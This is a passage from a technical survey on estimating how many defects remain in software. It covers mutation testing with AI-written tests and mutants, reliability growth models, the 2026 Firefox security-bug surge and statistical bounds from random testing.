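In the same experiments, suites that killed more mutants also detected more real faults, and this correlation was stronger than the one between statement coverage and fault detection. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that this analysis had not controlled for suite size. A larger suite kills more mutants and detects more faults simply because it contains more tests. Using real faults in four C and five Java programs, they compared suites of equal size and found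 only weak correlations. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, and the rest mostly added noise to the score.

Papadakis and colleagues also found that, among suites of the same size, those with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more faults than randomly chosen ones. Killing mutants is therefore a good way to improve a suite, even though the score poorly predicts how many real faults the suite will detect. The few attempts to predict residual defects directly are consistent with this. The paper cites one study in which mutation scores improved predictions of the number of remaining defects, and another that found only weak correlations between scores and later bug fixes.

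Mutants may still represent real defects better than defects that people insert by hand. Andrews (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, while hand-seeded faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. The vulnerabilities inserted in the AI Cyber Challenge were probably easier to detect than real ones, so hand-seeding can bias an estimate in either direction.

### When an AI model writes the tests

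*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the analysis with tests written by AI models. It used the buggy and fixed versions of 318 Java methods that had once contained a bug. Eleven models wrote tests for every version, and two of them did so both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which produced 101,123 tests in 8,268 suites. A suite detected the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

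The first results concern tests that the models wrote after seeing the fixed version. This resembles regression testing, where the code is right today and the tests should catch mistakes that somebody makes later. The table gives correlations with the share of real bugs detected, on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship:

| Suites compared | Mutation score | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Different samples of one model's suites | below 0.4 | mostly below 0.2 |
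| Samples pooled from all models | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| One average per model setting | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The score is good at ranking models as test writers, even when Zhao and colleagues fixed the number of tests per suite. It is much worse at predicting which of a single model's suites will catch more bugs. An overseer with one suite from one agent is in a situation closer to the first row of the table than to the last. Branch coverage ranked the models just as well, and it needs only one run of the tests instead of one per mutant. The last row rests on only 13 data points, and the models, such as Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are several generations old.

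But when the models wrote their tests from the buggy version, coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection, even when comparing models. Zhao and colleagues did not calculate a correlation for the mutation score, because they consider mutation testing inapplicable to code that may be faulty. Mutation testing starts with tests that all pass on the original program, since a test that already fails there cannot show whether it detects a mutation. If the original program is buggy, removing the failing tests removes the ones that expose the bug.

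*Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes the mutation score computable on faulty code. It keeps the failing tests in the suite and counts a mutant as killed only if a test that passed on the original code fails on the mutant. This method does not help when every test passes because the tests contain the same mistake as the code.

### How a test can lock in a fault

A Java method in Zhao and colleagues' study compares two pieces of text. It should return "true" when both contain "abc", even if one is a fixed string and the other is an editable buffer. The buggy version returned "false". A model wrote a test expecting "true" when given the fixed version, but with the same instructions it wrote a test expecting "false" when given the buggy version. The second test passes on the faulty code and would fail once somebody repaired it.

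A test derived from faulty code can even raise the mutation score. Suppose a shop offers free shipping on orders of $50 or more, but the code mistakenly requires `total > 50`. A test derived from the code checks that an order of exactly $50 is charged shipping, and it passes. The mutation tool then replaces `>` with `>=`, which happens to fix the bug. The test fails on this mutant, so the tool records a kill. A test based on the shop's written rule would check for free shipping and fail on the original code, so the usual procedure would discard it before calculating the score.

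Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of failure occurs when AI models write both the code and the tests, in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs ...*. Five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 233,300 short Python programs. Half of the prompts were deliberately defective, for instance ambiguous or incomplete. The researchers compared the programs' outputs with those of a reference solution and identified 73,785 faulty programs. They discarded the 59% whose faults were easy to trigger. From the rest, they kept the fault that was hardest to trigger for each model and task, 6,066 in all.

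They then drew suites from a pool of AI-written tests, adding tests at random until the suite matched the whole pool on one criterion, such as branch coverage or mutation score. A suite triggered a fault if one of its inputs made the faulty program behave differently from the reference solution. To detect the fault, a test also had to reject the faulty output. The averages over all models and benchmarks were:

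| Criterion for choosing tests | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | 1.4% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | 2.0% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | 1.8% |

Suites that triggered a fault detected it only about one time in twenty. In the other cases, a test supplied an input that triggered the fault, but the test passed despite the wrong output. Branch coverage is ahead of mutation testing on these averages, although the abstract reports a marginal advantage for mutation testing over coverage.

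The low detection rates are for faults chosen for their difficulty, so they are not typical of all AI-written code. They are also weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that mutants are not coupled to AI-made faults, because Just and colleagues did not select hard faults, and because most of the losses here came from wrong expected outputs, which no choice of mutants would correct. The easy faults are better evidence about the competent programmer hypothesis. About 16% of all the faulty programs failed more than 99% of the tests, so they were hardly "close to correct" as the hypothesis assumes, although the defective prompts must explain some of these failures.

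Hamidi and colleagues also tried hiding the code from the model. They gave it the task description and an input known to trigger the fault, and asked it to write the expected output. Detection by the suites chosen for mutation score rose from 1.8% to 8.5% on average, and to 28.6% in the best case. A real overseer, however, would not know which inputs trigger a fault. The reported rates for the coverage-based suites did not change, which is odd because correcting the expected outputs should help any suite that contains inputs that trigger the fault.

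### Asking a critic to kill the survivors

An AI model can use surviving mutants as a task list. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write a test suite for a Python module, then gave the mutants that survived it to a second session of the same model, the critic, which wrote tests to kill them. This repeated for up to four rounds, stopping early if two rounds in a row killed no new mutants. Otterson registered the design in advance and froze each initial suite so that any gain had to come from the critic.

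Across four modules, with five initial suites each, the critic killed 78% of the survivors on average, with a 95% interval from 59% to 94%. The result ranged from 50% on one module to 99% on another. Five initial suites that the same model wrote for one module killed between 29 and 45 of its 69 mutants, so a single suite's score is a noisy measure of the model.

In the earlier example, a 78% kill rate would remove 28 of the 36 survivors and raise the score from 0.80 to 0.96. An overseer who used the new score in the calculation with 12 defects would lower the estimate of remaining defects from three to about 0.6, even though the critic had not found or repaired any. Because the critic wrote its tests for those particular mutants, the mutants are no longer a fair sample of what the suite would miss. Hiding a random portion of the mutants from the critic would give a fairer score, though it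 would still measure how well the suite catches mutants, not real defects.

The loop also assumes the existing code is correct, so it drops any test that fails on the unmutated program. It dropped 19 such tests in Otterson's first experiment. In the shipping example, it would drop the test based on the written rule. A person should therefore read the discarded tests, because one of them may be the only test that found a defect.

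Otterson also tried a critic from another company, GPT-5.6 Terra, which killed on average 18 percentage points more of the surviving mutants. But 39 of its 66 extra kills came from a single run in which the Claude critic's replies were unusable, one because of its format and the next because it reached the output limit. An earlier analysis of the first experiment had also found an advantage for the second company's model, with a *p*-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶. Nearly all of that advantage disappeared once Otterson discovered that a lower output limit had been silently cutting off Claude's replies.

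Chang and colleagues provide better evidence that such loops help with real bugs. In their AdverTest system, one agent writes tests while another writes mutants meant to pass them. On Java bugs from real projects, it improved fault detection by 8.56% over the best earlier method based on language models and by 50.20% over EvoSuite, an older search-based tool. This was again regression testing, because the researchers gave the agents only the correct program and used the buggy version afterwards to evaluate the tests.

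### Mutants written by language models

Rule-based operators make thousands of changes without regard to the program's purpose. A language model can instead invent a few mistakes that matter to a particular team. ACH, a system at Meta, uses one model in three roles. According to Otterson, one agent inserts faults of a specific kind that worries engineers, another looks for equivalent mutants, and a third writes tests to kill the remaining mutants. An automatic filter then checks the new tests. The resulting suite is better at catching the chosen kind of fault, but the share of mutants it kills gives no information about how well it catches other kinds.

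Kiele and colleagues also showed the model the existing tests. In a single prompt, it received a programming problem, a correct solution and the problem's basic tests, and had to write a faulty version of the solution that would pass those tests. A far larger set of hidden tests then checked whether the mutant was faulty. On the HumanEval problems, 87.8% of the mutants from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the five models, passed the basic tests and failed at least one hidden test. The same model succeeded 12.2% of the time without seeing the tests, and Mutmut, a rule-based tool, succeeded with 4.4% of its mutants.

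Mutmut took less time per mutant, but it needed 54 seconds for each confirmed fault that the basic tests missed, compared with 37 seconds for the smaller GPT 5.1 Codex Mini when it could see the tests. Equivalent mutants were also rare. Of the 542 mutants Gemini wrote across both problem sets, 65 passed even the hidden tests. One of the researchers examined these by hand and judged only nine to be equivalent. Another 49 were faults that the hidden tests had missed, and the rest exploited ambiguities in the problem descriptions.

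These test-aware mutants are excellent for finding gaps in a suite, but they make its mutation score meaningless as an estimate. The HumanEval counts show why. Counting only the mutants that either the basic or the hidden tests caught, the basic tests would have these scores:

| Source of the mutants | Killed by the basic tests | Killed only by the hidden tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutmut | 1,473 | 126 | 92% |
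| Gemini, without seeing the tests | 143 | 20 | 88% |
| Gemini, after seeing the tests | 4 | 144 | 3% |

Every row uses the same tests and original programs, so a reported mutation score means little unless the report also describes how the mutants were made and whether their maker had seen the tests.

Other researchers have tried to make mutants resemble real bugs more closely. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, built SMART, which searches 130,000 past bugs for ones in similar code and shows them to the model as examples. They also trained the model on mutants that were coupled to real bugs. For 92.6% of the real Java bugs in their evaluation, tests that exposed the bug also detected SMART's mutants, compared with 57.9% and 32.0% for two earlier model-based methods. Accounts of earlier work differ on the gain over rule-based operators. Chang and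 colleagues cite an improvement of nearly 30% in real-fault detection, while Kiele and colleagues cite a rate 1.8 times as high.

A typical SMART mutant was still quite unlike the bug it was meant to imitate, with an average similarity of 0.38. Wang and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the tests that fail on the mutant with the tests that fail on the bug. If the two sets have sizes *A* and *B* and share *C* tests, the similarity is *C*/√(*AB*), which is 1 when the sets are identical. SMART also learned from bugs in existing projects, so it may imitate AI agents' mistakes less well if agents make different ones.

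### Checks that do not depend on the builder

The shipping example went wrong because the test was based only on the code. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) describe the same problem for an agent that writes code and tests from a specification. If the agent misreads the specification, the code and tests will both reflect the misreading and agree with each other. A second agent that reads the first one's code, tests or explanations can adopt the same misreading.

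They propose having a separate verifier check the code in two phases. In the first, the verifier writes tests from the specification without seeing the code, and these tests are then frozen. In the second, it reads the code and adds tests, including ones that kill surviving mutants. The builder receives descriptions of failures but never sees the tests, so it cannot tailor the code to them. The verifier reports defects but does not repair them. A person approves beforehand what the tests must demonstrate and makes the final decision on release.

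Sion and April tried the two phases on three small Python services, with 46 seeded faults and five runs per service. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the builder and, in a fresh session, the verifier. GPT-5.5 was an alternative verifier.

| Source of the tests | Seeded faults detected | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | 85.1% | 95.2% |
| Verifier, specification only | 90.6% | 96.3% |
| Verifier, specification and code together | 93.7% | 96.0% |
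| Verifier, both phases in order | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.5 as verifier, both phases in order | 85.1% | 96.6% |

The verifier working in both phases detected significantly more faults than the builder's own tests. In one service, for example, payment keys belonged to a user, and a seeded fault tied them to a login session instead. The builder had implemented the original rule correctly but never tested it. GPT-5.5 did no better than the builder, although comparing two models cannot separate the effect of changing provider from a difference in ability.

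The mutation scores predicted these differences poorly. GPT-5.5's tests had a higher mutation score but detected fewer seeded faults than those of the verifier that read only the specification. The builder's tests missed about 5% of the mutants and 15% of the seeded faults. The seeded faults were harder to detect by design, because each had to pass a set of basic tests.

The experiment did not test the case that motivated the proposal, in which the builder's code and tests share a misreading, because the builder's final program was correct in all 15 runs. A fresh session removes the influence of the first session's code and notes, but the same model may still misread an ambiguous sentence the same way twice.

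Independent tests can also be wrong. Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the verifiers' tests rejected correct behavior, and the researchers' software wrongly marked many more as failed because it could not run tests written in one common format. Even with that error corrected, blocking release after any failed test would have stopped a correct program in 8 of 15 runs with the two-phase Claude verifier. Someone has to check each failure against the specification before treating it as a defect.

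Reading the specification first also let the verifier report where the specification was unclear. It raised at least one open question in 91% of the runs. In Dong's study, most of the defects that every AI reader missed were cases where the specification did not settle the right answer, and asking the overseer might have resolved some of them. However, no verifier asked whether an administrator may read other users' documents, which was Sion and April's example of a question to settle before release.

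## Reliability growth models: extrapolating from the rate of discovery

Reliability growth models estimate how many defects remain in a program from the dates when earlier ones were found. If testers keep searching equally hard but find fewer defects each month, fewer probably remain. An analyst fits a curve to the running total of findings and extends it. The level where the curve flattens is the estimated number of defects the program started with. The method needs only a dated list of findings, which most projects already keep in a bug tracker. It doesn't require a second reviewer, seeded defects or mutants.

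### A fit by hand

Suppose testers find 40 defects in the first month and 24 in the second, with the same amount of testing, and developers repair each defect at once. The simplest assumption is that every remaining defect has the same chance of turning up in any month. Each month's count is then a fixed fraction of the one before, in this case 24/40 = 0.6. The testers can expect about 14 defects in the third month and 9 in the fourth, and the whole series adds up to 40/(1 − 0.6) = 100. They have found 64 of these, so 36 remain. For counts *n*₁ and *n*₂ from two equal periods, the formula is

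*N̂* = *n*₁² / (*n*₁ − *n*₂).

If the testers had found 28 defects in the second month, the total would be 133 and 65 would remain. Four extra findings nearly double the estimate of what is left, because the formula divides by the difference between two counts. Its standard error is roughly

*n*₁*n*₂√(*n*₁ + *n*₂) / (*n*₁ − *n*₂)²,

which is 30 for the counts of 40 and 24. The data are therefore compatible with no remaining defects and with nearly a hundred. If the second month yields as many findings as the first, the formula gives no finite total at all.

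Capture-recapture with two equally good reviewers gives the same formula. If each finds *n*₁ defects, and the first missed *n*₂ of those the second found, then both found *n*₁ − *n*₂, and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is *n*₁²/(*n*₁ − *n*₂). Hard defects therefore make this estimate too low as well. Suppose testers of the earlier program, with its 50 easy and 50 hard defects, have an 80% chance each month of finding each easy defect and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average they would find 45 defects in the first month and 12.5 more in the second, so the estimate is again 62 instead of 100.

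### What each model assumes about the remaining defects

Researchers have published more than a hundred growth models, and *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models for Forecasting* (Yim, 2025) reviews the main ones. The models differ mostly in what they assume about undetected defects.

The Jelinski-Moranda model starts with *K* defects, each of which makes the program fail at the same rate Φ. After *i* − 1 repairs, the program fails at the rate

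Φ(*K* − *i* + 1),

so every repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount. With 100 defects and Φ = 0.01 per hour, testers wait one hour on average for the first failure, two hours once they have found half the defects, and 100 hours for the last one. The model also assumes that developers repair each defect instantly without adding new ones, and that testers use the program as its customers will.

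The Goel-Okumoto model, from 1979, keeps most of these assumptions but describes the running total of findings directly. The actual count varies randomly around the mean

*m*(*t*) = *a*(1 − *e*^(−*bt*)),

where *a* is the expected number of defects that testers will eventually find and *b* is the rate at which they find each remaining one. At time *t*, the expected number still to be found is *ae*^(−*bt*). The hand calculation is a fit of this model with *a* = 100 and *b* = 0.51 per month.

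The Musa-Okumoto model has no finite total. Its mean is

*m*(*t*) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θ*t*),

where λ₀ is the initial failure rate, θ sets how fast the rate declines, and *t* is the time the program has spent running. Each repair lowers the failure rate by the same percentage, so later repairs achieve less than earlier ones. This is plausible if some parts of a program run far more often than others, because the defects in those parts come to light first. The count of findings keeps rising ever more slowly, as it also did when Paina and colleagues repeated an AI review of the same code.

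S-shaped models let discovery speed up before it slows down. The delayed S-shaped curve,

*m*(*t*) = *a*[1 − (1 + *bt*)*e*^(−*bt*)],

allows for the time that testers need to trace a failure to its cause. The inflection S-shaped curve,

*m*(*t*) = *a*(1 − *e*^(−*bt*)) / (1 + *ce*^(−*bt*)),

assumes that finding some defects makes others detectable, with a larger *c* for a stronger effect. The inserted vulnerability in pdfbox that kept the competing systems from reaching two others is an example.

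Three of these curves can pass exactly through 40 findings after one month and 64 after two:

| Model | Expected in month 3 | Found by month 100 | Remaining after month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed S-shaped | 7 | 72 | 8 |
| Goel-Okumoto | 14 | 100 | 36 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 17 | 278 | no limit |

A third month of testing might rule out the S-shaped curve, but it would rarely distinguish between the other two, because a count with an expected value of 14 typically varies by about four.

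### How well growth models predict

Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025), in *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, tested forecasts on 60 historical data sets, many of them decades old. For each, they fitted six standard curves to the first half of the record, then used the best-fitting curve to forecast the running total over the second half.

Researchers have also tried pooling data across projects, since a new project has too few findings for a stable fit. The simplest way is to assume that the new project has the same detection rate as a similar past one. If testers on the past project found 40% of the defects in their first month, then 40 findings in the new project's first month imply a total of 100. If the true rate in the new project is only 20%, the total is 200. Kim and colleagues used a more flexible method, training a neural network on the histories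 of projects with similar curves. They trained a second version on artificial histories generated with four of the standard growth formulas.

| Forecast | Median percentage error | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard curve | 15.5% | 14.4 |
| Network trained on other projects | 12.6% | 18.0 |
| Network trained on artificial histories | 11.9% | 12.2 |
| Network trained on both | 14.2% | 20.0 |

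Pooling real projects reduced the percentage error but increased the absolute error. Artificial histories reduced both, and the network trained on them beat the best standard curve on 38 of the 60 data sets. But tripling the number of artificial histories cut the percentage error to 9.8% and raised the absolute error to 17.1, so the gain depends on the settings and the measure.

A 15% error in the forecast total understates the error in predicting new defects, because the total includes defects that testers had already found when the forecast began. If a project had found 80 defects by the halfway point and 100 by the end, a forecast of 115 would be 15% too high for the total but 75% too high for new defects, with 35 predicted and only 20 found. None of these tests checks how many defects remained when the record ended, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge is hard to determine. The artificial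 histories cannot provide that check because all four formulas used to generate them assume a finite total and repairs that add no defects.

A growth curve can give a good short-term forecast even when the data don't support its eventual total. In *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, Huynh (2026) fitted a curve to the first 14 days of a published IBM record of 46 failures over 21 days. Those 14 days contained 30 failures. The curve predicted 19.1 failures for the last seven days, and 16 occurred, a difference well within chance. But the same curve implies an eventual total of about 99 failures, 69 of them after day 14.

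The fitted curve was still getting steeper over those 14 days and begins to flatten only at day 14.6, after the data used for the fit had ended. The total of 99 therefore depends on a slowdown that is built into the formula but had not yet appeared in the data.

Huynh argues that analysts should separate three claims: that a model is mathematically valid, that the fitted curve has a certain shape, and that the process which produced the failures has that shape. The audit can check the first two by computation, but the third needs statistical evidence. Huynh tested one procedure for getting that evidence on 200 simulated histories. In these, the change from speeding up to slowing down fell around the end of the observations, where a team deciding whether to stop testing would most want to detect it. The procedure gave a definite answer about the number of such turning points in only 22 histories,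 and 11 of those answers were wrong.

Small modelling choices also affected the forecasts for the IBM record and two other published histories. Two of the models originally set two parameters equal, and imposing that restriction changed the forecast by more than 5% in 17 of 18 comparisons. Three histories are too few to measure the general accuracy of growth models, but they show that a forecast can depend heavily on the analyst's choices, which readers can't see when only one forecast is reported.

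### Extrapolating the bugs in PROBE

A growth curve needs a measure of time, and the choice of measure can determine the result. Suppose the testers who found 40 and 24 defects had worked 100 hours in the first month but only 60 in the second. They would have found 0.4 defects an hour in both months. The monthly count would have fallen only because they tested for fewer hours, which gives no reason to think that defects are running out.

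Paina and colleagues faced this problem when they estimated how many of the bugs in PROBE's January 2025 copies maintainers would eventually fix. The projects together had between 175 and 378 bug-fixing commits a month, and individual projects alternated between quiet months and bursts of repairs. In calendar time, a lull in maintenance would look like a shortage of bugs, so the researchers measured time in bug-fixing commits. Each such commit advances a project's clock by one, even if it repairs only a bug introduced after January 2025.

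They used the 17 projects with at least 25 known bugs, which contain 2,445 of the 2,457. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of all eventually fixed bugs that maintainers fix within the first *x* bug-fixing commits, and let *f*(*x*) be its density, the rate at which that share grows. If the researchers observed *N* commits in a project, they could see only the bugs fixed within those *N*. The probability density of a fix at position *x* is then

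*f*(*x*) / *F*(*N*).

This expression does not include the project's unknown total, so the fit uses only how strongly the fixes are concentrated near the start. The researchers then divide the number of known bugs by the fitted *F*(*N*) to estimate the eventual total.

They tried three formulas for *F*. The exponential gives every remaining bug the same chance of being fixed at each commit, as in the Goel-Okumoto model. The Weibull lets that chance rise or fall as the bug ages, and the lognormal allows a much longer tail of bugs that are extremely slow to be fixed. They tested each formula by fitting it to the first half of every project's commits and predicting how many of the known bugs maintainers would fix in the second half. Maintainers actually fixed 1,049.

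| Formula | Predicted for second half | Error | Fixed within 5 years | Fixed within 10 years | Eventually fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 928 | 11.6% | 5,195 | 7,197 | 13,030 |
| Weibull | 957 | 8.8% | 5,326 | 7,471 | 15,089 |
| Lognormal | 1,008 | 3.9% | 5,884 | 9,389 | 747,859 |

The formula with the smallest error gives an eventual total about fifty times as large as the others. That total is hard to believe because it amounts to two bugs for every three lines of code. Under the fitted lognormal, half of the bugs would also still be unfixed after about six million bug-fixing commits, or over 30,000 years at the average project's pace.

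The observed bugs set a lower limit of 2,445 on the total but no upper limit, so rejecting the lognormal total does not show that the other two are right. Any curve that fits the data can be changed to include an extra group of bugs, of any size, that nobody will fix until after the observations end. Both *f*(*x*) and *F*(*N*) then shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same and the new curve fits exactly as well. The exponential and Weibull totals look reasonable because those formulas force the tail to be short. The test on the second half could not confirm the totals either, because it took the number of known bugs as given and checked only when maintainers fixed them.

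Forecasts over a limited period are more useful. The three formulas differ by 13% at five years and 30% at ten, if maintainers keep fixing bugs at the same pace.

These are forecasts of repairs, though, and maintainers may never fix many of the defects. About 7% of the AI agents' findings matched a bug that maintainers fixed within 18 months. Paina and colleagues found no sign that the agents' findings skewed toward bugs fixed early or late, so they extrapolated the match rate to ten years and got 21% to 27%. Yet the panel of AI judges had rated about 85% of the findings valid. By this estimate, more than two thirds of the valid bugs that agents report would still be in the code after a decade, and a curve fitted to maintainers' repairs would not count them.

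### How AI authorship and review change the assumptions

Most growth models assume that developers finish writing a program before testers search it for defects. Yim points out that developers who release updates every day or week keep adding defects while they remove others. They also keep extending their tests, so neither the total number of defects nor the detection rate stays constant. In seven years of outage records from machine learning services with billions of users, Yim found that one-parameter curves fitted poorly. General forecasting methods did better and predicted a year of outages from one cause to within 6%. But operating mistakes also cause outages, and a forecast of outages doesn't estimate how many defects remain.

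AI agents that write code continuously make this problem worse. Suppose agents add 20 defects to a program each month, and testers have a 40% chance of finding each defect present. The program eventually settles at 50 defects at the start of each month's testing, and testers find 20 of them. If the testers' chance were only 5%, the program would settle at 400 defects, and they would still find 20 a month. The steady rate of discovery matches the rate at which agents add defects, but it is compatible with almost any number remaining.

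Repairs can add defects too. In a variant of the Jelinski-Moranda model, each repair succeeds with probability *p*, and the failure rate after *i* − 1 attempts is proportional to *K* − *p*(*i* − 1). With *K* = 100 defects and *p* = 0.8, developers need about 125 repair attempts. A curve fitted to the repairs would correctly predict the number of attempts but overstate the original number of defects by a quarter.

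Rewriting has the opposite effect on the count. An agent that replaces a module may remove defects that nobody ever found, and may introduce new ones. Testers then stop finding defects in the old module even though they had not found them all. Mao and colleagues found that AI-written code received more edits than human code in the months after it was merged, so such replacements may become more common as agents write more of the code. Paina and colleagues warn of a related distortion in their own data, where late fixes become harder to trace back to the original copy as a project changes. If some of those fixes drop out of the record, the original bugs will appear to run out too soon.

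New code may also get less use. The blogger fffej compares hidden bugs to insurance claims that are "incurred but not reported", such as a car crash over Christmas that the insurer hears about in January. Users find bugs by running the code, so if AI makes the amount of code grow faster than its use, each line runs less often and its bugs take longer to appear. Early comparisons between AI and human code would then favour the AI code even if both had the same number of bugs.

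The Goel-Okumoto model shows how large this effect could be. If users ran each line half as often, the program with 100 defects would produce about 23 findings in the first month and 17 in the second, instead of 40 and 24, making the code look much better. The two-month formula would still give a total of about 100 on average, but its standard error would rise from 30 to about 96. fffej offers no measurements, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. Comparisons that follow code for only 90 days after merging, like Kraishan's, are especially vulnerable to it.

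The detection rate can also jump when a team changes its AI reviewer. On Yang and colleagues' review tasks, it was 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.9% with Opus 5. Suppose a program has 200 defects and the two models review it in turn, with repairs in between. If both rates apply to every defect, the older model finds 95 and leaves 105, of which the newer one finds 75. Because the count falls only from 95 to 75, the two-period formula gives a total of about 450, and an overseer would conclude that about 280 defects remain when only about 30 do.

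An overseer who had measured both rates on known bugs could avoid this error by dividing each count by the corresponding rate. In practice, the defects the older model missed are probably harder to find than average, so the newer model would find fewer than 75 of them and the bias would be smaller.

### The Firefox discoveries of 2026

The opposite error occurs when an old detector's discovery rate has levelled off and a better detector arrives. Firefox is a well-documented example. Outside researchers and Mozilla's engineers have searched it for security bugs for many years, by hand and by fuzzing. Mozilla released fixes for roughly 20 to 30 security bugs in each month of 2025, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), and the average was 21.5, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). An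 analyst extrapolating from that record would have forecast another 20 to 30 for each month of 2026.

The first increase came in February, after Anthropic used its Claude models to search Firefox for bugs. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), the search led to more than 100 bug reports, and Mozilla had fixed most of them by the release of Firefox 148. Mozilla then built its own system on top of its fuzzing tools. Each AI agent searches one file for a bug and writes a test case that demonstrates it, which filters out most false findings.

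Fixes rose to between 60 and 70 a month in February and March, although The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose* gives 76 for March. In April, with a stronger Anthropic model called Claude Mythos Preview, they reached 423. Mozilla breaks that number down as follows, with the three middle rows splitting 111 bugs roughly equally:

| How the bug came to light | Bugs fixed in April 2026 |
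|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

The burst came from better detection, since many of the bugs were old. One had been in the code for 15 years and another for 20. Fuzzers had missed another for years because it appeared only in a table with more than 65,535 rows. These bugs were already present in 2025, but could not be inferred from the monthly count at the time. A growth curve fitted to fuzzer findings can at best estimate how many bugs fuzzers will find, and fuzzers had almost no chance of finding these.

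It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the model. Mozilla credits both stronger models and better ways of directing them, and says that each new model improved the whole system. Security Boulevard describes a test by a critic who used cheaper models in a custom setup and found eight vulnerabilities, two of which Mythos had also found. Either way, the detection rate changed abruptly. The number of fixes also depends on how fast people can repair bugs. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, so the April peak partly reflects a surge in repair work.

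A growth model would record no findings for the sandbox escapes that Mozilla prevented by changing its browser's design. The sandbox confines code from websites, and outside researchers had repeatedly escaped it by tampering with shared objects called prototypes. Mozilla stopped code from modifying prototypes at all, rather than fixing each case. Its engineers later saw in the logs that AI agents had often tried this route and failed.

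Removing several hundred bugs must have left fewer of those present in April, but nobody knows what fraction was removed. Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all the hidden bugs, and its agents were still searching only selected parts of the code.

Later counts do not establish whether the supply of vulnerabilities is running out. *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (Antipov, 2026) reported 76 vulnerabilities at the end of September. A month later, *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (TecStudio, 2026) reported 167 security fixes in Firefox 159. Both figures are lower than April's 423, but April's figure covers a whole month and October's covers one release.

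Mozilla also changed how it publishes fixes. In Firefox 150, three public advisories covered 316 bugs found by its own staff and tools. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now issues a separate advisory for each memory safety bug it finds internally, and that it has released new versions more often since September. The advisory count would rise sharply after that change even if the number of bugs stayed the same, while more frequent releases would tend to put fewer fixes in each one. Braun and Kerschbaumer caution against using such counts to measure security.

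New detectors were still finding bugs in Firefox in the autumn. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) gives OpenAI's own count as 81, although TecStudio's headline credits OpenAI's tools with all 167 fixes in Firefox 159. The published figures do not include the ages of the 81 bugs. The earlier AI searches missed any that predate April, and developers added any others later. Either way, the 81 bugs do not show that Firefox is running out of bugs.

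An overseer could separate depletion from better detection by rerunning the old model as a control. Suppose a model found 100 bugs in a set of files in April, and the same model with the same settings finds 20 in October, after repairs. The repairs have removed most of the bugs that model can find. If a newer model finds 90 bugs in the October files, the old model did not report at least 70 of them. Running the newer model on the April copy would show how many of the 90 were already there. An AI model can repeat a search this way for as long as its vendor keeps it available, whereas human testers remember the code. A growth curve fitted to one model's findings in unchanged files would then have a nearly constant detection rate, but its estimated total would still include only the bugs that model can find.

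## Estimating the chance of failure from random testing

Random testing estimates a program's chance of failure without estimating how many defects it contains. A tester draws inputs at random, runs the program on each and counts the failures. Hard-to-find defects do not bias this estimate in the way they bias capture-recapture and growth curves, because a defect that few inputs trigger adds little to the chance of failure. However, the method needs both inputs that resemble real use and a way to recognise a wrong output.

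### The zero-failure bound

Let θ be the chance that the program fails on one randomly drawn input. If the draws are independent, *n* tests all pass with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. The value of θ at which this would happen only 5% of the time is

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who has seen *n* passes and no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that θ is below about 3/*n*. If the payment system processes 3,000 random payments correctly, its failure probability is below about 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/*n*.

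A single failure raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/*n*. Strictly speaking, the test count must restart from zero after developers repair the defect, because the repair may have introduced another. The same applies to every change an agent merges, so a program that agents edit many times a day may never complete a long run of tests on one version.

A program can have many defects even when the bound on its chance of failure is low. For example, a program with the ten one-in-a-million defects described earlier would pass all 3,000 tests 97% of the time.

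### Tests that resemble real use

The bound applies to real use only if each kind of input is as common in the tests as in real use. Suppose foreign refunds make up 2% of real payments but 0.1% of the tests, and the program gets all of them wrong and nothing else. Then θ is 2% in use but only 0.1% in testing, which is compatible with 3,000 clean tests. In general, if no kind of input is more than *k* times as common in use as in testing, the bound on θ in use is 3*k*/*n*. If the tests leave out foreign refunds, *k* is infinite and the tests provide no bound.

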